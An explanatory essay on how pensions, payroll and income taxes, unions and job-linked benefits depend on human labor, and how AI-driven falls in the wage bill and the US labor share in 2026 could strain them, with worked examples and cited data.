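# Social institutions that depend on human labor, and what AI does to them

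## What it means for an institution to depend on human labor

Income tax, social insurance, training levies and trade unions all depend on firms needing to employ and pay people to produce anything. Governments take a share of the pay, and unions bargain by threatening to stop work. Artificial intelligence (AI) reduces the need for workers when a firm can use it to produce as much as before, or more, with fewer employees. Governments may be able to replace the revenue they lose, but that would not settle whether ordinary people can keep the influence they had because their work was needed. Some writers fear "human disempowerment", a general loss of influence in which people no longer command resources or affect what the economy and the state do.

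A public pension is the simplest example of an institution that depends on human labor for money. Suppose a country's firms produce 1,000 billion a year and pay 600 billion of it to workers. The pension system collects 20 percent of that pay, or 120 billion, and pays it directly to retirees, an arrangement known as pay-as-you-go. Over ten years output grows to 1,300 billion, but AI does the extra work and total pay stays at 600 billion, so the pension system still collects 120 billion. If the law requires pensions to keep up with national income, they now cost 156 billion. The system is 36 billion short, even though the country is 30 percent richer and nobody has cut the contribution rate or evaded contributions.

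Real pension accounts contain the same assumption, usually unstated. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), on the main United States public pension, projects that the program's cost will rise from 15.37 percent of taxable payroll in 2026 to 20.45 percent in 2085. As a share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces), the cost rises from 5.3 percent to a peak of about 6.9 percent in 2084. Dividing the GDP share by the payroll share puts taxable payroll at roughly 34 percent of GDP at both ends of the period. So nearly all of the projected strain comes from ageing, while taxable pay roughly keeps pace with the economy for six decades. If taxable payroll were half as large a share of GDP in the 2080s, pensions costing the same 6.9 percent of GDP would take about 41 percent of taxable payroll.

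### Wage bill, labor share and tax base

The wage bill is the total that a firm or a country pays its workers, which equals average pay times the number employed. The labor share is the wage bill, including benefits, as a percentage of total income or output. In the pension example, the wage bill stayed the same while the labor share fell from 60 to 46 percent.

The two can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that pay in the same country had risen by a tenth, to 660 billion, while output rose to 1,300 billion. Workers as a group earn more, but the labor share has dropped to 51 percent. The pension system collects more too, 132 billion, but remains 24 billion short of what it promised. An institution whose costs rise only with prices might do well in that country, but one whose costs follow national income would not, so rising wages alone don't show whether an institution can cover its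 costs.

A tax base is what a tax falls on, such as wages, profits or spending. Lawmakers define it, and it rarely matches the whole wage bill. For example, the Social Security Administration's *2026 Long Range Economic Assumptions* (2026) tracks a "taxable ratio", the share of covered earnings on which people owe the payroll tax. Earnings above a yearly ceiling aren't taxed, so a raise for an executive who already earns more than the ceiling increases the wage bill but not the tax base.

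### Three kinds of dependence

A pension system funded by contributions has funding dependence, because its money comes from wages or from charges on employers for each worker or each unit of pay. A union has leverage dependence, because its power comes from people's ability to withhold work that others need. Entitlement dependence exists where a benefit or a legal duty arises only because someone is, or has been, employed, as with sick pay, an employer's health plan, or a firm's duty to give notice before a dismissal.

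Many institutions depend on labor in more than one way. Unemployment insurance usually draws its money from payroll, and only people who have held a job can claim it. Different kinds of dependence need different remedies. A finance minister can cover a pension shortfall with another tax, and a legislature can extend health coverage to people without jobs, but neither step restores a union's ability to stop production.

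The test for all three is what the institution would lose if the country's wage bill fell by half while its output and laws stayed the same. Holding output fixed distinguishes this case from a recession, in which pay and production fall together and almost every public body loses money. Holding the law fixed excludes the political response, which may well come but can't be taken for granted. The size of the cut is arbitrary and not a forecast, but it has to be large enough for indirect effects to show.

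If we apply it to the country at the start, when output was 1,000 billion, wages fall from 600 to 300 billion, and the other 300 billion goes to the owners of firms.

Payroll tax revenue depends entirely on wages. If total wages fall from 600 billion to 300 billion, a 20 percent tax raises 60 billion instead of 120 billion. Raising the rate helps only up to a point. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) prove that the most a government can raise from taxing labor, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches one. This is because even a 100 percent tax on wages cannot take more than labor's share.

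A value-added tax (VAT), which consumers pay as part of the price of what they buy, is a harder case. VAT is not levied on wages, and the 300 billion is still in the economy, but revenue depends on who receives that money because workers and owners spend different shares of their income. If workers spend 90 percent and owners spend 50 percent, total spending falls from 740 to 620 billion, and VAT revenue falls with it by about 16 percent. These spending rates are invented, but revenue falls wherever owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, or spend more of it abroad.

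Korinek and Lockwood use a standard result to explain why the loss is real but partial. Over a lifetime, with later sums discounted to today's value, a household can spend what it owned at the start plus what it earns by working. The normal return on savings doesn't add to this total because it only compensates for waiting. A constant 25 percent tax on spending therefore has the same effect on the household as a 20 percent tax on both its wages and its initial wealth. This makes VAT partly a tax on wages, but unlike a payroll tax, it also taxes owners when they spend.

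For a union, the answer depends on how firms halved the wage bill. If they pay the same number of people half as much, a strike still stops production, and the union loses only part of its dues. If they keep pay the same but employ half as many people and use machines for the rest of the work, a strike may stop much less than it used to. The wage bill is the same in both cases, so where workers' leverage matters, the test must also include how many people are employed and how easily the employer could do without them.

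The last example is a public broadcaster funded by a flat fee on every household. If total wages in the economy halved, the number of households would stay the same, so the broadcaster would lose no income. If the rules exempt households on welfare benefits, however, its income depends partly on employment, because job losses can move more households onto benefits. The broadcaster employs staff, but only the source of its income matters here.

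### How wages came to carry so much

Most of the laws behind these institutions assume mass employment without stating it. Lawmakers chose wages as a source of revenue because wages were large, fairly steady, and easy to collect from through employers. The history of withholding at source, in which an employer deducts income tax from pay and sends it to the government, shows how this dependence arose.

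According to the legal historian Ajay Mehrotra's *From Contested Concept to Cornerstone of Administrative Practice* (2016), Britain had a crude form of tax withholding in the early nineteenth century, and the United States borrowed the idea for its Civil War income tax. Congress brought withholding back with the permanent income tax of 1913 but repealed the practice in 1917. Banks and corporations resented the unpaid work, and the New York banker Mortimer Schiff complained that some railway companies had to double their clerical departments. The Treasury settled for reports on who had received what. Between the wars the income tax fell mainly on the wealthy, so there were relatively few paychecks to collect it from.

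The Social Security Act of 1935 required employers to deduct pension contributions from wages, which meant the government had to deal with roughly 3.5 million employers and more than 30 million employees. One early administrator called the work "the largest bookkeeping job in the world". When the Second World War brought a mass income tax, a system for collecting money from wages was already running.

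Congress then extended payroll withholding to the income tax. The Senate Finance Committee's *Current Tax Payment Act of 1943* (1943) explains that people had been paying tax the year after they earned the income, which had become a hardship at wartime rates and a risk to revenue. From July 1, 1943, employers would withhold 20 percent of pay above an exemption. For a married man without dependents who earned $75 a week, that came to $10.20. Employers would hand over the money under the rules already in force for social-security taxes.

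The new system covered "wages and salaries only". The committee had found it "impracticable" to withhold from business profits, farm income, rent, interest and dividends, and it also left out the wages of farm laborers and servants in private homes. People with these kinds of income had to estimate their own tax and pay it during the year. For administrative reasons, withholding started with income that passed through a payroll office.

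Governments came to rely on taxing pay because people report it more fully than business income. In the tax-compliance estimates for 2001 that Mehrotra reproduces, Americans reported 99 percent of their wages and salaries, while owners of unincorporated nonfarm businesses reported 43 percent of their net income. By one estimate Mehrotra cites, withholding brings in about 70 percent of all income tax receipts.

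Something similar seems to have happened almost everywhere that became rich. In *Employment Structure and the Rise of the Modern Tax System*, Jensen (2022) assembled data on 100 countries, with long series for the United States (1870–2010) and Mexico (1960–2010). As countries develop, more workers become employees rather than working for themselves, starting with the better paid. As employment spreads to lower-paid workers, the income at which people start to owe income tax falls. Jensen argues that the spread of employment drove the growth of the income tax base because employers can report each worker's pay.

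The process would not necessarily reverse in the same way. In Mehrotra's figures, Americans reported 96 percent of their interest and dividends, for which banks and companies only had to send in information. The practical obstacle that decided the matter in 1943 is now much smaller, and wages are still the main tax base partly because nobody has had to replace them.

### How much tax comes from pay

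The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, publishes the standard comparison. The figures below come from its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), which has final data for 2023. Social contributions, which Americans call payroll taxes, are charges on wages that governments set aside for social insurance. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

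| Country | Personal income tax, % of all tax | Social contributions, % of all tax | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26.4 | 38.4 | 64.8 |
| United States | 40.0 | 23.5 | 63.5 |
| Denmark | 57.2 | 0.2 | 57.4 |
| Japan | 18.3 | 39.1 | 57.4 |
| France | 21.5 | 33.2 | 54.7 |
| United Kingdom | 30.2 | 19.1 | 49.3 |
| OECD average | 23.7 | 25.5 | 49.2 |
| Australia | 42.6 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| Chile | 9.3 | 5.6 | 14.9 |
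| Colombia | 7.0 | 7.3 | 14.3 |

Germany has the highest combined share in the OECD and Colombia the lowest. Denmark and Japan have the same total, but Japan's comes mostly from social contributions and Denmark's includes very little from them, so looking only at social contributions would wrongly suggest that Denmark hardly depends on wages.

The last column overstates the dependence somewhat, since people also pay income tax on dividends, rents, business profits and pensions. *Disentangling personal income tax revenue in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025) separates these sources for the first time, for 29 countries. Employment income was the largest source in every country, supplying more than 80 percent of income tax revenue in nine, 60 to 80 percent in fifteen, and 40 to 60 percent in five. On average, income tax raised 8.6 percent of GDP, including 6.0 percent of GDP from employees' earnings.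 If that proportion, about 70 percent, held across the OECD, social contributions and income tax on employment would together supply around 42 percent of all tax revenue. This figure is rough because some self-employed people also pay contributions. It also leaves out VAT, which supplies another 20.5 percent of revenue and is indirectly linked to wages.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put labor's contribution at about three quarters of US federal revenue. They attribute 36 percent of revenue to payroll taxes and 49 percent to the individual income tax, only a fifth of which comes from business and investment income. These figures add up to three quarters only if retirement income counts as labor income. That is defensible for a pension someone earned at work, but it makes labor's share higher than it would be if only current wages counted.

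Wages have been a steady tax base as well as a large one. Between 2007 and 2010, during the financial crisis, corporate tax revenue in the average OECD country fell from 3.6 to 2.7 percent of GDP and personal income tax revenue fell from 7.8 to 7.2 percent, while social contributions rose from 8.2 to 8.6 percent.

Governments have recently come to rely more on taxing pay. Total tax revenue in OECD countries reached a record average of 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024. Income tax revenue rose as a share of GDP in 28 of 36 countries and social contributions rose in 26. According to the OECD (2025), governments were raising effective tax rates on labor to meet spending pressures. The combined tax on a single worker with average pay rose again in 2025 in 24 of the 38 member countries (OECD, *Taxing Wages 2026*). *Financing of Social Protection* (OECD, 2026) describes labor income as the main financing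 base for social protection in most countries. It warns that this base is under pressure from shrinking working-age populations and from technologies that may replace labor, though it calls AI's effects on employment and wages uncertain.

### Which institutions depend on what

Institutions also differ in whether they depend on total pay or on the number of people employed. Suppose a firm replaces ten clerks with two engineers, each paid five times a clerk's salary. The wage bill is unchanged, so a payroll tax without a ceiling raises as much as before. But a flat charge per employee raises 80 percent less, eight fewer people have whatever benefits came with the job, and the union has eight fewer members who could strike. The table sorts the main institutions by what they draw on and by whether they are affected by changes in total pay or in the number of people employed. The entries describe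 the usual design, and national rules vary.

| Institution | What it falls on or draws power from | Kind of dependence | Responds to pay, headcount or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social contribution or payroll tax | Pay, often up to a ceiling | Funding, direct | Both; pay above the ceiling adds nothing |
| Personal income tax | Personal income, mostly from employment | Funding, mostly direct | Both |
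| Value-added tax | Consumer spending | Funding, indirect | Both, through what households spend |
| Training levy | Usually a percentage of payroll | Funding, direct | Both |
| Flat charge per employee | Number of employees | Funding, direct | Headcount |
| Pay-as-you-go pension | Contributions from pay; a record of past work | Funding and entitlement | Both |
| Unemployment insurance | Contributions from pay; a previous job | Funding and entitlement | Both; claims rise as headcount falls |
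| Employer's health plan | A current job | Entitlement | Headcount |
| Notice and dismissal rules | A current job | Entitlement | Headcount |
| Trade union | Ability to withhold work; members' dues | Leverage and funding | Headcount for strikes, both for dues |
| Corporate income tax | Profits | None | Neither directly; revenue rises if profits replace wages |
| Broadcaster's household fee | Number of households | None | Neither |

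## Firms that use AI in place of employees

Any fall in a country's wage bill comes from changes at individual firms. Suppose a firm pays 100 workers a total of 10 million a year. It dismisses 40 of them, who together earned 4 million, and buys AI services that do their work for 1.5 million a year. Its output, its other costs and the pay of the remaining 60 stay the same. The firm saves 2.5 million a year, which it can keep as profit or pass on to customers by cutting its prices.

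| Example firm, per year | Before | After, if it keeps the saving | After, if it cuts prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Payroll | 10 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| AI services | 0 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Added profit | 0 | 2.5 million | 0 |
| Saving to customers | 0 | 0 | 2.5 million |

These numbers are invented. They leave out any charges that the employer owes on top of gross pay, which would make the saving larger.

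### Labor-light firms and their lookalikes

The example firm has become labor-light, meaning it has far fewer employees for its output than others in its industry because AI does the work.

Oil companies and power stations also produce a great deal with few people, because wells and turbines do most of the work. But their competitors also employ few people, and no pension system came to rely on wages that these industries never paid. By contrast, the example firm used to pay 4 million in wages, and its competitors may still be paying theirs.

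Outsourcing can have a similar effect on a firm's accounts. If the firm had given the work to a local contractor with 40 clerks on the same pay, its payroll would have fallen by 4 million, but the country's wage bill would not have changed. AI companies have employees too, so some of the money spent on AI services also becomes pay, but much less than with a contractor.

A startup may have only ten employees because it is a year old. Judging whether that is unusually few requires knowing how many employees other startups in the same business had at that age.

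### Startups built around AI

Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of this kind. It covers startups that went through Y Combinator, a program that gives young companies money and advice, between winter 2020 and fall 2024. According to a summary by Antoine Buteau, 990 of the 2,891 startups had publicly tagged themselves as AI companies, and the other 1,901 were the comparison group. The staff numbers came from Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company whose records for January 2025 covered 2,233 of the startups.

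Kim and Koning then repeated the exercise on US startups that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024, using PitchBook, a database of private companies. They trained a classifier to estimate, from a company's description, how likely it was to be an AI startup. It would score an AI startup higher than a non-AI startup about 81 percent of the time.

HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the average AI startup from Y Combinator had about 13 workers and the average non-AI startup about 42. When Kim and Koning compare startups in the same industry that began at about the same time, AI startups are only 25 percent smaller. In the PitchBook sample they are 12 percent smaller, perhaps partly because the classifier put some startups in the wrong group. The Y Combinator gap lasts for at least three years after startups leave the program, so AI startups aren't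 just hiring a few months later.

AI startups also employ a different mix of staff. Engineers' share of the workforce is 13 percent greater at AI startups, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers are each about 15 percent lower. The median AI startup has three levels of seniority, one fewer than the comparison group, according to BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI First companies*. Senior engineers earn more than junior administrators, so the wage bill may not shrink as much as the headcount. If average pay were 15 percent higher at a firm with 25 percent fewer people, its payroll would be only about 14 percent smaller. The study measures headcount, so it can't show how much less AI startups spend on wages.

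Kim and Koning distinguish startups whose employees use AI tools from AI startups, which build AI into what they sell. They measured tool use by searching job postings for names such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. AI startups named such tools 2.6 times as often as others, but naming them did not predict a smaller staff. Building AI into the product predicted roughly ten fewer employees than at comparable firms. The difference was largest in services such as tutoring and customer support, where AI startups had about 30 percent of the usual headcount.

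Gamma, which sells software that makes presentations, has about 30 employees and millions of users. A design agency would need people to discuss, draft and revise each client's slides. Gamma's customers type a request into the software and revise the slides themselves with it, so AI does some of the agency's work and the customer does some of it unpaid.

The finding about tools seems weaker to me than the finding about products.

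Job postings are a crude guide to what employees use, and staff records from January 2025 predate the AI models of 2026. Kim and Koning also caution that their results are correlations. Founders who build an AI product may have picked a business that needed few people anyway.

Investors valued the AI startups about as highly as the others despite their smaller staffs. In the PitchBook sample, valuation per employee was 76 percent higher. Kim and Koning infer from this that each employee creates more value, but a valuation is what investors will pay for profits they expect later. Two startups can each be worth 40 million when one has sales of 4 million and the other has almost none. Enthusiasm for AI could raise valuations without changing output, and it also gives startups a reason to tag themselves as AI companies. The study establishes that these firms are small for their age and industry,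 but not that they are labor-light, because it does not measure how much they produce.

### Revenue per employee at OpenAI and Anthropic

Revenue is a closer measure of a company's output than its valuation is. The research group Epoch AI tracks revenue per employee at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The companies' staff numbers are reported only sporadically, so Epoch assumes that each company's staff has kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. For comparison, the chipmaker Nvidia had revenue of $5.1 million per employee in the annual report that Epoch used.

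Anthropic has since published its own figures in a filing to list its shares. It had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, and its revenue per employee over the previous 12 months was more than $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

OpenAI's ratio is harder to determine. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. In July, an organization chart by Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*, still showed roughly 4,500. Revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Annualized revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes'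 *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

| Company | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $35.3 billion, 12 months to September | 5,300 | $6.7 million |
| Anthropic | $67.8 billion, third quarter times four | 5,300 | $12.8 million |
| OpenAI | $40 billion, third quarter times four | 4,500 | $8.9 million |
| OpenAI | $50 billion, annualized in November | 4,500 | $11.1 million |
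| OpenAI | $50 billion, annualized in November | 8,000, if it met its plan | $6.3 million |

Even the low estimates are above Nvidia's figure, but they are weak evidence of how much AI has replaced employees, because both companies spend so much of their revenue on computing. A firm with five employees that buys computing for 9 million and resells it for 10 million has revenue of 2 million per employee, but it has added only 1 million of value, or 200,000 per employee.

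This effect is large at Anthropic, which had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. Based on its September staff, that is $6.3 million of revenue per employee, or $2.7 million after computing costs. In the first half of the year, personnel costs were 19 percent of revenue and 43 percent of what remained after computing costs. Subtracting all computing costs overstates the effect, because some of the computing trains future models and is closer to investment. Still, computing costs were almost three times personnel costs, so Anthropic resembles a power station at least as much as it resembles the example firm.

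### Three ways to a smaller payroll

A firm can cut staff, as the example firm did. HCAMag lists several companies that have linked such cuts to AI. Block, a payments company, went from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited "intelligence tools". Salesforce, a business software company, cut 4,000 customer support jobs. The reasons companies give for cuts are hard to check, since an executive may prefer to talk about AI rather than weak sales or earlier overhiring.

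Firms can also use AI to produce more without hiring. The example firm now needs 60 people for the work that used to take 100, so if its sales grew by two thirds, it could keep the same 100 employees and its payroll of 10 million. Without AI it would have needed about 167 people and a payroll of 16.7 million. Nobody loses a job, receives notice or claims unemployment benefit, but the firm has about 67 fewer jobs than it would have had. Many of those jobs might have gone to beginners. HCAMag cites a report in which 30 percent of US human-resources leaders said they were shifting away from entry-level hiring.

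A firm that uses AI in place of employees can also reduce total payroll by taking sales from a firm with more staff. Suppose the example firm changes nothing and loses all its customers to a new competitor that uses AI services and hires 60 people. The example firm closes, and its 100 employees lose their jobs. Total payroll falls by the same 4 million, although the competitor has only added staff. The startups in Kim and Koning's study had no large staff to cut, but they can reduce total payroll in this way.

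Looking only at firms that use AI gives a misleading picture of its effect on employment. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, but that growth doesn't measure what happened to jobs at its customers or their competitors. New firms may make up for jobs lost elsewhere. *Prompted to Start* (Bena and colleagues, 2026) finds that startups in industries more exposed to generative AI are smaller but more numerous, with a net gain in industry employment.

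### Where the wages go

The 4 million that the example firm used to pay in wages is still in the economy, but other people receive it. The AI supplier gets 1.5 million. If it spent its revenue as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, it would spend about 820,000 on computing and 290,000 on its own personnel. The supplier's employees would receive about 7 percent of what the 40 workers used to earn.

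Most of the computing money goes to the companies that run data centers. Cape Fear Advisors note in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, lists Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers and puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data center's cost. The operators also have to buy electricity. Part of this money becomes pay for chip designers, builders and electricians, so the final loss of wages is smaller than the example firm's accounts suggest, though the AI companies' accounts do not show by how much.

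Anthropic has already committed much of its future revenue. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months, about twice the company's revenue over the previous 12 months.

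If the example firm keeps its prices the same, its owners get the other 2.5 million. Owners of AI companies have so far gained mainly from rising share values. Investors raised Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, but the company made an operating loss in the third quarter.

If the example firm's rivals adopt the same AI services, competition may force all of them to cut prices, and customers would get the 2.5 million saving instead. AI suppliers also face pressure to cut prices. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. If the example firm's AI bill fell by half, the firm would have another 750,000 for profit or price cuts.

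Some of the money that firms used to spend on wages may go abroad. When a German firm replaces employees with a Californian company's AI, part of what it paid in German wages becomes American revenue, and if the firm's shareholders live elsewhere, its added profit leaves Germany too. If a Californian firm bought the same AI, the government that used to tax the wages could still tax more of the money.

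The combined annualized revenue of the AI suppliers OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). These figures don't measure lost wages, because some of the revenue comes from consumers and some from firms that use AI for work they had never paid anyone to do.

### High pay and stock awards at AI companies

AI companies have few employees but pay them extremely well. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. That is equivalent to about $1.2 million a year for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September, or twelve times the average pay at the example firm.

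Much of this pay is in shares. Stock-based compensation rose by $1.9 billion from a year earlier, while cash compensation rose by $510 million. In the United States, shares paid to employees are generally taxed as wages when they vest, meaning when the employee gains full ownership of them. The taxable amount is their value on that day, so a rising share price increases taxable labor income even if the company hires nobody. Income tax revenue from wages could therefore hold steady or rise while many ordinary jobs disappear. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is a likely place for this to happen.

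The increase may not last. Share awards lose value when the share price falls, and large amounts can become taxable in a single year, for instance around a stock-market listing. The money also does not reach every institution that relied on the lost wages. Social Security taxes earnings only up to a ceiling, so one employee earning $1.2 million contributes far less to it than twelve earning $100,000 each.

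## Whether the national wage base is shrinking

The example firm cut its payroll by 4 million, but the national wage bill falls by that much only if the 40 people it dismissed never earn anything again. If all 40 instead find new jobs at their old pay, total pay returns to where it started. The firm still produces as much as before, and the 40 now add to output elsewhere, so national output rises and the labor share falls even though nobody earns less.

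Price cuts could provide money for those new jobs. If the example firm's lower prices save its customers 2.5 million, and they spend it at other businesses that pay out 60 percent of their receipts in wages, 1.5 million of it becomes pay. Lower prices may also bring in new customers, though this varies by product. Halving the price of preparing a tax return won't lead anyone to file more returns, but cheap legal advice might attract people who have never consulted a lawyer.

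These offsets can be slow or incomplete. If the 40 find work at three quarters of their old pay, the wage bill stays 1 million lower. Unlike most earlier machines, AI may also be able to do the new jobs, in which case customers would spend their savings on things that take few people to make. Firm-level studies can't measure the net result, but national statistics record it.

### The labor share and the wage bill in 2026

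In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the US labor share at 52.9 percent of output in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau has since revised the figure to 52.8 percent (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP.

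By the Commerce Department's broader measure, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of all income produced in the country in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half. This percentage is lower than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure partly because it leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, which the Bureau estimates and includes.

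Meanwhile, the wage bill was growing. The next table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August figures for the business sector, including farms. The wage bill, the dollar value of output and the labor share are calculated from the other rows.

| US business sector | Change, second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hours worked | +0.4% |
| Hourly pay and benefits | +3.6% |
| Wage bill in dollars | +4.0% |
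| Quantity of output | +2.5% |
| Price of output | +4.7% |
| Value of output in dollars | +7.3% |
| Labor share | about −3%, or 1.7 percentage points |

Consumer prices rose slightly faster than hourly pay, so the wage bill bought only about 0.2 percent more than a year earlier.

In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein, an economist and former adviser to President Biden, calculates the change in labor's share as growth in hourly pay, minus inflation, minus growth in productivity (output per hour). If inflation is measured by output prices, the year's figures give 3.6 − 4.7 − 2.1, or about −3.2 percent. Productivity growth was close to its average since 1947, but it was unusual for prices to rise 1.1 points faster than pay. The record low therefore seems to result more from inflation than from firms suddenly needing much less labor. AI could still have played a part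 if workers who feared replacement settled for smaller raises, and Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* mentions researchers who think AI is already holding down pay.

The third quarter of 2026 looked more like automation. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent while labor costs per unit of output fell, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. In nonfarm businesses, productivity also grew quickly in the third quarter of 2025, at a rate of 5.2 percent, and then slowed to 1.6 percent in the fourth.

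Other rich countries have not, on average, seen the same decline. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) covers the United States and eleven other countries, including Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Japan. It describes the labor share as declining in industrialized countries, but in its own figures the share rose on average in the other eleven, by 0.06 percent a year between 1995 and 2021. At that rate, a share of 60 percent would have reached about 61 percent. Total pay in those countries as a group at least kept pace with output. The data end before generative AI came into wide use, so they cannot show its effects, but they do show that a rich country can adopt new technology for decades without its labor share falling.

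### What the labor share leaves out

Part of the decline in the American labor share comes from business owners reporting their pay as profit. Suppose a dentist who owns her practice earns $300,000 a year. She can take all of it as salary, or take $120,000 as salary and $180,000 as profit, which may lower her tax bill. The second option reduces recorded labor income by $180,000, though her work is the same. Bernstein cites the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share to this kind of relabelling. Much of the missing labor income is in professional services, finance and health care, where the owner and the worker are often the same person.

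An economist who wants to know whether work has lost value should add that income back, but a pension administrator shouldn't. US payroll taxes generally don't apply to the part of it that an owner of this kind of company takes as profit, so the tax base has shrunk even though the owner works as much as before.

The income of the self-employed is also hard to classify, since a plumber's earnings are partly pay for work and partly a return on a van and tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector. If employees average $40 an hour, a plumber who works 2,000 hours counts as having $80,000 of labor income, whether the business made $50,000 or $150,000. Statisticians can avoid this assumption by looking only at corporations, but relabelling distorts the corporate figures most.

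Depreciation also affects the labor share, because output that only replaces worn-out equipment is nobody's income. Suppose output is 100, wages are 55 and depreciation is 10. The labor share is 55 percent of total output, but 61 percent of output after depreciation. If the country then produces 5 more just to replace computers that wear out quickly, labor's share of total output drops to 52 percent, while its share after depreciation stays the same. Spending on AI chips could have this effect. But depreciation can't be the whole explanation for a falling labor share, because corporate profits, which are officially measured after depreciation, rose 22.8 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026 (Batten 2026, *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*).

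The business cycle is the least helpful of the usual explanations. The labor share tended to rise when unemployment was low, especially before 2000, because workers who can easily find another job can ask for higher pay. Bernstein points out that this time it has fallen during a period of low unemployment. The latest readings are provisional. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, cited a labor share of 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026, which the government soon lowered to 53.7 percent.

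### Rival causes, and how much came before AI

Economists were arguing about the decline long before ChatGPT. Autor and Kausik list explanations including technology, globalization, changes in market structure, weaker unions and an ageing population.

Automation lowers the labor share when machines take over tasks that firms used to pay people to do. Trade can lower it when the most labor-intensive work moves abroad. Market power can lower it without any change in how or where the work is done. If a cable company with no competitors raises its prices by 10 percent without changing its staff or their pay, its labor share falls by about 9 percent. A related explanation is that sales have shifted toward very large firms that pay out little of their revenue in wages.

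Law affects the labor share by changing workers' bargaining power. In February 2026, the Trump administration proposed a rule that would make it easier for firms to treat workers as independent contractors. In *A new low for American workers*, Crosby (2026) cites an estimate that an employee can cost a business up to 30 percent more than a contractor. She argues that such measures may lower the labor share. A rule proposed in 2026 can't explain a decline that began decades earlier, however.

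The timing of the fall in the labor share limits how much of it AI can explain. Crosby gives a labor share of 63.9 percent for the first quarter of 2000, 11.1 percentage points above the latest figure. One can calculate the share in other years from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' indexes of labor costs and prices, because the labor share is the labor cost of a unit of output divided by that unit's price.

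| Period | US labor share | Part of the fall since 2000 that had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% | – |
| 2017 average | about 56.5% | about two thirds |
| First quarter of 2024 | about 54.7% | about five sixths |
| Second quarter of 2025 | about 54.6% | about five sixths |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% | all |

The middle rows are approximate, since they apply indexes for all businesses to a figure for nonfarm businesses, and the figure for 2000 comes from an older dataset. Even so, about two thirds of the fall came at least five years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The share barely moved between early 2024 and mid-2025, while many companies were adopting AI tools. Generative AI could account for some of the drop since then, which is less than a fifth of the total. Earlier automation may well account for more.

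The timing is similar for profits. In a note that Axios quotes, the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli finds that returns on capital were higher in the years after the pandemic than in the years before it, and were still high in early 2026.

### Can a smaller share mean higher pay?

Average hourly pay equals output per hour times the labor share. Suppose workers produce $100 an hour and receive 60 percent of it, or $60. If automation cuts their share to 57 percent but raises output to $110 an hour, they receive $62.70. At that share, they earn more than before as long as output exceeds about $105 an hour.

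Autor and Kausik turn this into a theorem. They assume competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning twice as many machines and workers produce twice as much. Under those assumptions, the labor share at which pay is highest depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. Pay would be zero if labor's share were zero, however much the economy produced. Pay can also be low with too little automation, because each hour of work produces little. If the highest pay lies between these extremes, it occurs where a small percentage cut in labor's share would raise output by the same percentage.

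They then estimate how the labor share in real countries compares with the level that maximizes wages. In the United States between 1954 and 2019, a 1 percent fall in the labor share, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent, was associated with 2.4 percent higher pay. They conclude that the labor share is above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve countries, and that its decline contributed about 16 percent of US real wage growth over the period.

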